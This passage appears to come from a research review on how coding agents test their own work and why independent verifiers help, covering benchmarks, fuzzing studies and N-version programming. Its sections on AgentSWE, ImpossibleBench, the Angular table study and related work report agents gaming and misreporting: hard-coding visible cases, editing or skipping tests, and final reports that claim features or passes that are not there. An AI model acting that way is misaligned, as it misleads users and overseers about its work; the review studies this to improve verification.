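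In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build and improve other agents. In five of the 25 tasks, the coding agent received a working agent and tried to raise its benchmark score. The cases visible to the coding agent came from the same pool as the hidden ones. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In 14 of the 25 runs on these tasks, the researchers found code written for particular visible cases. One version, which used keywords to match each task to prepared instructions, gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

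In ten other tasks, the coding agent had to build a complete agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific papers. Eleven runs finished with a visible score of at least 90 out of 100, and their hidden scores averaged 9.9. Despite its size, this gap is harder to interpret as evidence of fitting, because the coding agent saw only two cases and the six hidden cases were designed to cover requirements that those two left out. An AI model also graded the results against a list of criteria, so the scores include its mistakes.

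One of the 11 runs hard-coded its two visible cases. But across all the runs that built an agent from scratch, 58 percent of the hidden executions that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the delivered agent simply crashed or ran out of time. In a third group of tasks, which involved adding features to existing agents, one model received feedback about a violated requirement in eight of its ten runs and still delivered an agent that violated it.

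Removing the visible cases would not have helped. Wang and colleagues varied the number of cases they gave the coding agent on the translation task. It scored an average of 0 on the hidden tests with no visible cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four, over three runs each.

### A demonstration that passes without the library

Comparing visible and hidden test scores can miss the problem if all the tests examine the same part of the work. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table for web pages, written in React, and had them recreate it for another framework, Angular, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The original table served as the specification.

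The researchers had 222 tests of how the table behaves in a browser. A library does nothing on screen by itself, so the tests operate a small demonstration page that is supposed to use it. In some runs, the agents could run these tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. In half of those runs, the researchers also warned the agents to treat the tests as an aid rather than the goal. In every run, they told the agents to write reusable building blocks, not a single large demonstration.

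| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs where the demonstration bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Could run them, with a warning | 6 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, and the researchers built the demonstration pages themselves to test them. With access, the scores were almost perfect, but in seven of the 12 runs the demonstration page contained its own code for sorting, selecting rows or other functions, while the library's version was missing or unused.

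Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run with a perfect score, they replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same to a library that the demonstration did use, 12 of the 29 failed. Another agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. In its final message, the agent described a finished reimplementation and reported "222 passed".

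More browser tests of the same kind, visible or hidden, would not have exposed this, but a programmer who tried to use the library would have discovered it quickly. Tables built with access to the tests did behave much more like the original, and access did not force the agents to neglect the library. Claude Opus 4.7 used its library throughout in four of its six runs with access and scored 222 in each. GPT-5.5 used its library throughout in only one of six, the run that scored 161, in which it never ran the tests.

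Ma and colleagues consider both dishonesty and incompetence as explanations. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what it was leaving out. Yet several final messages listed library features that the code did not contain or use, as if the agent had not noticed. With two agents, one task and three runs for each combination, the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

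### Tests that contradict the specification

Researchers can measure gaming separately from inability by making the task impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the specification. For example, if the specification implies that a function should return 4, the altered test expects 5. They told the agents to follow the specification and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes must have taken a shortcut, because an agent that lacks the skill fails, and so does one that follows the instructions.

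On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 percent when one expected answer was wrong, even though a correct solution would fail. It passed 54 percent when the tests also contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that treated the test's input as a special case. On single-function programming problems with one wrong answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent. More capable models generally took more shortcuts, though they would be expected to take fewer if inability were the cause. Newer Claude models were an exception, taking fewer than an older one.

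The working conditions also mattered:

- **Instructions.** On the programming problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent.
- **Access.** Hiding the tests reduced shortcuts almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits to them but not special cases in the code.
- **Repeated attempts.** Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average shortcut rate from 33 to 38 percent, and the share of ordinary tasks solved from 80 to 83 percent.
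- **A way out.** When agents could stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

An agent that passes the altered test has taken a shortcut, but it may not have known that. Some agents justified following the altered test as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

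In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) looked for this knowledge in the agents' written reasoning. They used 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took no shortcuts in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol took one in 86 percent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Of two models added later, Gemini 3.6 Flash took one in 100 percent of its attempts and Kimi K3 in 69 percent.

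In 97 percent of the attempts with a shortcut, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. It explained the conflict clearly in only 30 percent of the final reports. Kimi K3 did so in 70 of its 83 cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120.

The agent took these shortcuts partly because it was told to follow the specification and also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and it could not do both. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction to put the specification first, leave the bad test failing and report it, the agent took no shortcuts in 280 further attempts. Many of the original shortcuts may therefore have been a choice between conflicting instructions. Even so, the agent should not have hidden that choice from the user, as it did in about a third of the cases. Clear instructions may work less well on larger tasks,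 since GPT-5 was told to follow the specification in ImpossibleBench and still took shortcuts on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks.

An agent can also get a misleading pass by choosing which tests to run. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that noticed its change had made a test fail, reran the tests in a mode that skipped that one, and declared "Tests passed!" without mentioning the failure. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, the share of passes that agents had not earned rose over several generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rate of shortcuts measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for the next.

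## Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

An agent's own tests can be misleading even when the agent has not gamed anything. The agent may misread the specification and write both the code and the tests to fit that misreading, so the tests pass even though both are wrong. It may also leave something out of both the code and the tests.

The shop's specification makes delivery free for orders of £50 or more. Suppose the agent reads this as "more than £50". It writes `total > 50` in the code and adds a test that expects a £5 delivery charge on a £50 order. The test passes, and it looks careful because it checks the exact boundary. Mutation analysis makes the test look even better. When the tool changes `>` to `>=`, the program becomes correct and the test fails, so the tool counts the correction as a planted fault that the tests caught.

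Sion and April call this a common-mode failure, an engineering term for two parts failing together from a shared cause, in this case the agent's interpretation. They also describe a delayed version of the omission problem, in which an agent implements the whole specification correctly but tests only the part it had in mind. If a later change breaks the untested part, the tests still pass.

### An option that does nothing

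This short Python program prints a file. Its specification includes an option, `--line-numbers`, that should put a number in front of each line.

```python
import argparse

def main(args):
    parser = argparse.ArgumentParser()
    parser.add_argument("file")
    parser.add_argument("--line-numbers", action="store_true")
    options = parser.parse_args(args)
    for line in open(options.file):
        print(line, end="")
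    return 0

def test_line_numbers():
    assert main(["--line-numbers", "poem.txt"]) == 0
```

The program accepts the option and stores it as `options.line_numbers` but never uses it, so the poem comes out without numbers. The test checks only that the program finishes normally, so it would catch a crash or an "unknown option" error but not the missing numbers. Someone who sees that `test_line_numbers` passed may assume that the numbering works.

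Line coverage is still 100 percent, and mutation analysis gives only weak evidence of a problem. A mutation tool could flip the stored value from true to false without making the test fail, but since nothing uses the value, a programmer might dismiss this as a harmless change that no test can detect. The remedy is to test that the first line of the printed text starts with a 1.

### Ten Linux programs rebuilt from their manuals

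The same fault can occur many times in real builds. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, conducted at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux programs in C. The programs ranged from `tac`, which prints a file's lines in reverse order and took about 400 lines of code, to `less`, which shows long texts one screen at a time and took about 19,600. The agents used the published manuals as the specification and could not run the existing programs or read their source code, although the model may have learned something about them in training.

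The work went through five stages:

1. An agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and wrote tests for each of them. It added the original project's public tests where there were any.
2. An agent designed the program and listed the points that the manual left unclear, and a person decided them. A critic agent reviewed the design until it had no more objections.
3. Agents wrote the code one checklist item at a time, running the tests and fixing failures as they went.
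4. An agent with no memory of writing the code audited the program against the manual, the checklist and the tests. It either accepted the program, sent it back or asked a person to settle an ambiguity.
5. Another fresh agent searched for security faults, with the help of tools that detect memory errors while a program runs. After each round of repairs, the program went through stage 4 again.

The agents wrote the first tests before any code existed, so those tests could not simply describe what the code already did. But the same model wrote both the tests and the code from the same checklist.

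In `less`, eleven options did nothing because the program read and stored them but never used them. Still, 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, and the problem went undetected in four audits. Shafique and colleagues found that some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option. The design correctly listed gradual scrolling as a requirement for several options, but no agent wrote the code for it. Agents also declared features complete when they had written only a placeholder, and sometimes skipped a feature, falsely claiming that someone had agreed to drop it.

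The rebuilt `make` had larger gaps. Many software projects use `make`, which reads a file of instructions and runs the commands that turn source code into a finished program. The agents' version passed all the tests they had written and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.

The researchers discovered this when they used it to try to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite. These attempts exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug. The packages were a better check than the agents' tests partly because their build instructions were written by people who had never seen the agents' checklist. Those instructions also use many features of `make` together, as real users do.

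The auditors kept finding real faults in `make`, which is why it needed so many rounds. But an auditor's acceptance was weak evidence that a program was complete. In `grep`, which searches text, one option from the manual was missing altogether, and none of the four audits, the agents' tests or the original project's own tests detected this.

Auditors also reported faults that did not exist. An option in `grep` limits how many matching lines it prints, and the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. One auditor concluded that the program should reject negative numbers, and an agent changed the code to do so. The next auditor reread the manual and reversed the change. This correction took another full round and worked only because the manual was clear on that point. Where the manuals contradicted themselves or differed from what the original program did, a person had to run the original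 and decide which behaviour to follow.

### The same programs under fuzzing

Shafique and colleagues also compared the finished programs with the latest human-written versions by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. The agents' programs did well. One method fed the programs about 12 GB of random data with random combinations of options. Another used AFL++, a tool that repeatedly alters sample inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The agents were not allowed to fuzz their own work, so they could not have fitted it to this test.

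A program failed if it crashed or hung. The researchers traced each failure to its cause and counted each cause once per program.

| Program | What it does | Human-written version | Agent-built version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Prints files | None | None |
| `dash` | Runs typed commands | 2 crashes | None |
| `dc` | Calculates | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `grep` | Searches text | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `less` | Shows text by the screen | 3 crashes | None |
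| `make` | Builds programs | 1 crash | None |
| `ptx` | Lists words in context | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
| `strings` | Finds readable text in files | None | None |
| `tac` | Prints lines in reverse | 1 crash, 1 hang | None |
| `tnftp` | Transfers files | 7 crashes | 1 crash |
| **Total** | | **15 crashes, 4 hangs** | **2 crashes, 3 hangs** |

The human-written programs had 19 failures and the agent-built ones had five. No agent-built program had more failures than its human-written counterpart. Seven of the 19 failures were in `tnftp`, but without that program the count is still 12 to 4.

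In their summary, the researchers describe the agents' code as less prone to memory errors and more prone to hangs. The difference in memory errors is clear. For instance, the human-written `less` could read one position past the end of a table, while the rebuilt version has no such table. Both crashes in the agent-built programs came from existing libraries that the human-written versions also use. The claim about hangs holds only as a share of failures. Hangs made up three of the agent-built programs' five failures and four of the human-written programs' 19, so the agent-built programs had one fewer hang. One of those three did come from poor design by the agents, whose `ptx` used such a slow method that a 2.6 MB file without line breaks kept it running for more than ten minutes.

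Programs with such large gaps can do so well because this kind of fuzzing does not check whether a program does its job. A version of `less` that ignores an option passes as long as it keeps running. Leaving out a feature can even prevent a crash. The human-written `tnftp` crashed on some input because it handles characters outside the basic English set. The rebuilt version avoided that crash, but it silently discards such characters when a user types them.

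Agents can also find memory errors more easily than missing features. Reading past the end of a table is wrong whatever the manual requires, so a tool can detect it without interpreting the manual. In `less`, the security auditors and their tools found more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never filled. To notice a missing feature, somebody has to read the manual correctly and think to check for the feature. Timing also matters, because the researchers fuzzed the completed programs, while the failed builds came from an earlier version of `make`.

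The study suggests that agents with good tools and human supervision can write C programs that rarely crash, but that their own tests are poor evidence that those programs are complete. It covers one model and one build of each program, and it does not measure how often an agent's tests give the wrong result.

### Wrong code accepted and right code rejected

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how often agents' tests accept wrong code and reject right code on 619 programming tasks. For each task, an agent wrote tests for a reported problem. The researchers ran these tests on the faulty program, the developers' fix and many other patches that AI agents had written. About a third of the 82,579 patches were correct according to the projects' official tests.

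| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. Lu and colleagues counted runs with no clear verdict as neither acceptance nor rejection, so the true error rates are somewhat lower than the table suggests.

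Suppose half of the patches an agent writes are correct. At these rates, with every unclear run counted as an error, a patch that passes GPT-5.6 Sol's tests has at least an 81 percent chance of being correct (0.502 / (0.502 + 0.114)). A patch that fails them has up to a 36 percent chance (0.498 / (0.498 + 0.886)). The 81 percent is probably too high for an agent that tests its own work. The patches in the experiment came from many different agents, so the tests and patches were less likely to reflect the same misreading.

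Some of the disagreements are debatable. In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start when its settings listed more than one default address. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not, so it accepted a patch that counts as wrong. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that counts as right. Neither the order nor the error message appears in the problem report. The researchers had removed tasks with visibly weak official tests, but they had also removed tasks that agents found easy, so the results apply to difficult cases.

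A clearer specification does more to prevent incorrect tests than to prevent missing ones. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked them to write complete test suites without seeing the code. Claude Opus 5 wrote the strongest tests. The correct programs passed 96 percent of them, but the tests detected only 55.5 percent of the planted faults. When the same model built programs from the same specifications, those programs passed 92 percent of the reference tests. The model could evidently work out most of what the specifications required, but its own tests left much of it unchecked.

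One planted fault made a command that should accept several file paths ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test tried only one path and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5's test tried two and caught it. Letting the agents run the correct program while they wrote their tests did not raise their scores, so their weakness seems to be in choosing what to test. Egashira and colleagues also found that many of the test sets were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference sets contained.

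One wrong test is enough to make a correct program fail, so even a small share of wrong tests can make a set unreliable. If each test has a 96 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a correct program passes a set of 20 only 44 percent of the time (0.96^20). *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured test sets that four models wrote from specifications alone. Correct human-written programs passed only 30 to 56 percent of the sets, depending on the model. The sets caught between 13 and 84 percent of wrong programs.

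### When the agent tests its own code

These experiments mostly measure how well agents write tests for code they did not write. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' tests of their own code with hidden tests. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, each stage extending the agent's earlier code. When an agent's last test run in a stage had passed, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time.

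The researchers also looked at stages in which the agent's tests touched every stated requirement but the code still failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused the failure in 54.4 percent of them. In another 24.3 percent, the agent had missed a case or implemented only part of a requirement. These figures probably understate omissions, because they exclude every stage in which the agent forgot to test a requirement altogether. In 95 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed that its earlier code was wrong.

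The effect is easy to overlook when a benchmark relies on the agent's own tests. In *TensorBench* (2026), Yan and Kjolstad asked seven agents to make 199 changes, nearly all of them new features, to a framework for calculating with large arrays of numbers. An attempt passes if the project's existing tests and the agent's new tests all pass. Pass rates ranged from 22.1 to 64.8 percent. The benchmark has no hidden tests for the new features, so only the agent's own tests check them, and nobody knows how many of the passes are wrong.

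In 19 of the 82 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, every test it had written passed but an older test failed, because the agent had broken something its own tests did not check. Yan and Kjolstad also had two AI models look for empty tests, which pass whatever the code does. The two models flagged such tests in 25.5 percent of the runs they judged for Qwen3-Coder and 17.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five agents rarely wrote such tests. The agents had instructions not to run the test suite, so the results do not show how their tests would have developed in an ordinary loop of testing and repair.

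*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models in two situations. In one, the agent received a program that the developers had already fixed and only had to write tests for the fix. In the other, it had to set up the project, fix the fault and write the tests. An AI judge scored the tests from 0 to 1, once by reading them and once by running them. People who checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on tests agreed with nearly all of them.

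When the agents also had to write the code, the score from reading their tests fell for all six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Its score from running the tests fell only from 0.86 to 0.81, and GPT-5.4's rose. Running the tests mainly shows whether they fail before the agent's fix and pass after it, which even a poor test can do. In one case, an agent's test for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, loaded a function that existed only in the repaired version. On the old version, the test stopped with an error before it checked anything. An automatic check gave it full marks because it failed before the fix and passed afterwards.

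Guan and colleagues conclude that agents often write trivial tests that their own code will pass, so that they can finish quickly. They also suggest that agents pay less attention towards the end of a long task. The comparison cannot separate these explanations from the simpler one that the agents no longer had the developers' fix to guide them.

Self-written tests still helped the agents build better programs. When the researchers removed test-writing from the full task, the agents' scores for code and project setup fell.

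## What makes a second check independent

A team that distrusts a builder's tests can ask a separate verifier, a person or another agent, to write more tests. How much this helps depends on how well the verifier notices faults that the builder overlooked.

Suppose the builder's tests miss 10 percent of faults, and so do the verifier's. Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If the misses are independent, the verifier misses 10 percent of the faults that got past the builder, so both miss only 1 percent of all faults (0.1 × 0.1). If the verifier misses exactly the same faults as the builder, both miss 10 percent and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between, the share is

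P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.09φ

where φ is the correlation between the misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.3 already gives 3.7 percent. It can also be negative, if the verifier concentrates on what the builder neglected.

The builder's and verifier's misses can be correlated even if the two never communicate, because some faults are harder to notice than others. Suppose one fault in ten is hard, and the builder and verifier each miss 55 percent of the hard faults and 5 percent of the rest. Each misses 10 percent of all faults, but 3.25 percent are missed by both (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), more than three times the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent.

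### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The calculated benefit is very large if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared each program's 241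 outputs per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. To see whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and calculated

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that no version fails on an input, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇), and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. Independence predicts about 126 inputs on which at least two versions fail. There were 1,255, an excess of about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

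Shared teaching does not explain this, because the common faults the researchers analysed all involved students from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This fault made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. In a questionnaire, the students named similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

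Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed a casual classroom process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, a lower rate than the critics had published for any of their own programs.

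The critics also said they had found very few identical faults in their own experiment. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote compares only the outputs. The critics had not tested for such shared failures. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did test for them, in a study of 20 programs, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

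Neither side settled how strong the correlation would be in large programs written by professionals. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still called the matter "a debatable topic", and Lyu had been one of the original critics. The question may be unanswerable for life-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such software needs.

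In the 1986 experiment, a majority vote among three versions still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 18, from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001.

### Coding agents make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and five agent systems in place of the students. The agents used 23 AI models and wrote in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

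Most of the failing versions shared one geometric mistake. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. If the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, the smallest circle that contains them has the longest side as its diameter. Many versions instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger, so they could wrongly reject points that fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Among pairs of faulty versions from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex, OpenAI's agent, was the only system whose accepted programs never failed.

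Ron and colleagues also tested voting with every possible group of three from the 48 versions. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and they recommend it on that basis. But one very poor version caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single version would have been about 173. Voting works well when only one of the three versions is wrong, but if two share a mistake, they outvote the correct one.

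In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than by chance, though less often than programs from the same model. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, and 24 percent when they came from the same model. No combination performed better than the best single model.

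Their calculation treats every test as equally difficult, so some of the correlation comes from hard tests rather than from similarities between the models. This makes no difference to a user, since a fault that every model misses does the same harm whatever the reason. The 12 models were also older or smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

It is less clear whether better models make more varied mistakes. In the contest problems, stronger models' failures had less in common with those of the other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two accurate models both got a question wrong, they were especially likely to give the same wrong answer. The two studies used different measures, since the contest study counted failures on the same test whether or not the wrong outputs matched.

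### Four ways to separate a verifier from a builder

Software engineers have long had rules for keeping verifiers independent. The 2005 edition of Standard 1012, from the engineering organisation IEEE, names three kinds of independence (IEEE, 2005). Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means a separate organisation chooses what to test and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers do not control the verifiers' budget. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition.

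These rules guard against ordinary pressures on people. A 1993 National Academies Press report on the Space Shuttle's software calls independence the most misunderstood feature of such checking, and warns that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut it just when a project needs more. NASA funds and manages independent verification separately from the project under review.

Sion and April adapt the three kinds to agents. They divide technical independence into separate context and separate model, and replace money with incentives.

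| What is separate | What it requires of the verifier | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | It has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests | It adopts the builder's misreading of the specification |
| Model | It runs on a different AI model | Both make the mistakes typical of one model |
| Management | The builder's software cannot start, configure or stop it | The builder skips the check or ends it early |
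| Incentives | Its goal does not depend on the builder's success | It approves faulty work to get it released |

A check can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, if an agent calls a rival company's model to review its code but decides for itself when the review is over, the check has a separate model but no separate management.

The evidence for separating context is fairly strong. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming tasks, and left out those whose faults were easy to expose. Tests that models wrote from the task description alone caught 25 percent of the faults. When the models had seen the faulty code first, their tests caught 14 percent, and asking them to reason step by step did not help. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance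 Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models also saw faulty code before writing tests, and on average only 2.98 percent of their tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one.

### A fresh verifier on three small services

Sion and April then measured what separate context and a separate model each contribute. They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote the first themselves, which stores documents and takes payments. Two AI models that took no other part in the study wrote the others, for booking rooms and lending equipment. The services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was one small change to a correct reference program, chosen so that the visible tests missed it and the hidden tests caught it.

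The experiment ran five times on each service:

1. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and revised them for up to five rounds.
2. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation wrote tests from the specification. It then read the builder's program and added more, including tests for planted changes that its earlier ones had missed.
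3. The researchers ran each set of tests on the 46 seeded faults.

One verifier used the same model as the builder, and another used GPT-5.5, from a different company. This table gives the average share of faults each set of tests caught over the five runs.

| Service | Faults | Builder's own tests | Fresh verifier, same model | Verifier from another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 14 | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
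| Room booking | 17 | 84.7% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Equipment loans | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| **Average of the services** | | **85.1%** | **95.4%** | **85.1%** |

To check whether such differences were due to chance, Sion and April used a preregistered sign test, which counts how many faults each side caught more often and ignores ties. The fresh verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties. If each of those 12 faults were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 0.006. The same-model verifier did better than the GPT-5.5 verifier on 13 faults and worse on none, with 33 ties. The corresponding probability is 0.0005, after a correction for running two tests.

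Sion and April had revised the documents service after a pilot to include more subtle interactions, which might have favoured the verifier. On the other two services, the fresh verifier still did better than the builder on seven faults, all in the booking service, and worse on none. On equipment loans, the verifier and the builder caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

The builder's tests missed a seeded fault in how the payment service handles retries. When a customer pays, the shop's software attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request. If the connection drops and the customer tries again, the service recognises the key and does not charge twice. The specification ties the key to the user, but the fault tied it to the login session, so a customer who logged in again before retrying would pay twice.

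The builder's program handled this correctly in every run, but none of its tests logged the user in again. A similar fault affected the marker that records how far a user has read through a list of documents. Over five runs, the builder's tests had ten chances to catch one of these faults and never did. The fresh verifier caught them six times.

The same-model verifier was useful because it missed few faults, even though its misses were far from independent of the builder's. Over all 15 runs there were 230 chances to catch a fault. The builder's tests missed 34 and the verifier's missed ten. If the misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same fault in the same run once or twice. They did so at least nine times, five of them on the one equipment-loan fault that neither ever caught.

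A fresh reading also exposed gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points unspecified for the documents service, including how to ignore capital letters in languages other than English. The same-model verifier, working from the specification alone, flagged that gap in four of five runs, while the builder and the GPT-5.5 verifier never did.

### Does the verifier need a different model?

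A different model could still be useful as a verifier despite this result. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have written weaker tests for these particular services. It also did less work, using about 70,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier.

The more important limitation is that the builder never produced a faulty program. All 15 passed the visible and hidden tests, so every fault in the comparison had been planted. A different model should help most when the builder's model misreads a specification, because a fresh copy of that model may misread it in the same way. The experiment contained no such misreadings. Nogueira and colleagues studied mistakes that models actually made, and found that changing the model reduced the overlap, but not enough to make failures independent. Ron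 and colleagues also studied real mistakes, but they compared agent systems rather than models, and found a similar pattern of shared failures within and between systems. The services in the experiment were also small. When the Wisconsin researchers had agents rebuild larger programs, auditors with fresh context repeatedly overlooked options that did nothing.

Reading the builder's code did not harm the verifier in Sion and April's experiment, where the code was correct. The code in Konstantinou and colleagues' study was faulty, so the two results need not contradict each other.

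*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the same two kinds of separation for reviewers, who read the work and list its errors instead of writing tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten each of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. In the first run, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7 percent), while two fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7 percent.

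However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance. The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from it being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than a fresh session of Claude. The misses were correlated here too: both reviewers missed the same 65 errors, compared with the 54 expected if their misses were independent. On code alone, the fresh session of Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which is consistent with Sion and April's result.

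Song's figures are less certain than theirs. Song used an automatic matching rule to determine which errors a reviewer had found, and could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the original output. The first run also gave one of the best results for the mixed pair. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

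Tests written by AI may also be better at catching AI mistakes than human mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that such tests miss faults in human-written programs much more often than faults in model-written ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses them to grade people's work, but mildly reassuring when an agent wrote the program.

For a team with a limited budget, a fresh context is the safer first step because it costs little and has helped in direct comparisons. A second model is worth adding if it is about as capable as the first, especially when the specification is easy to misread. These studies do not measure the benefit of separate management or incentives, so the argument for those still relies on experience with people.

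### When the verifier's tests are wrong

An extra set of tests also brings extra false alarms. In Sion and April's experiment, between 7 and 11 percent of the verifiers' tests failed on the reference program, but 282 of the 323 failures occurred because the harness could not run tests that needed arguments. The rate of real false alarms was between 0.7 and 2.3 percent, depending on the verifier and on whether it had seen the code.

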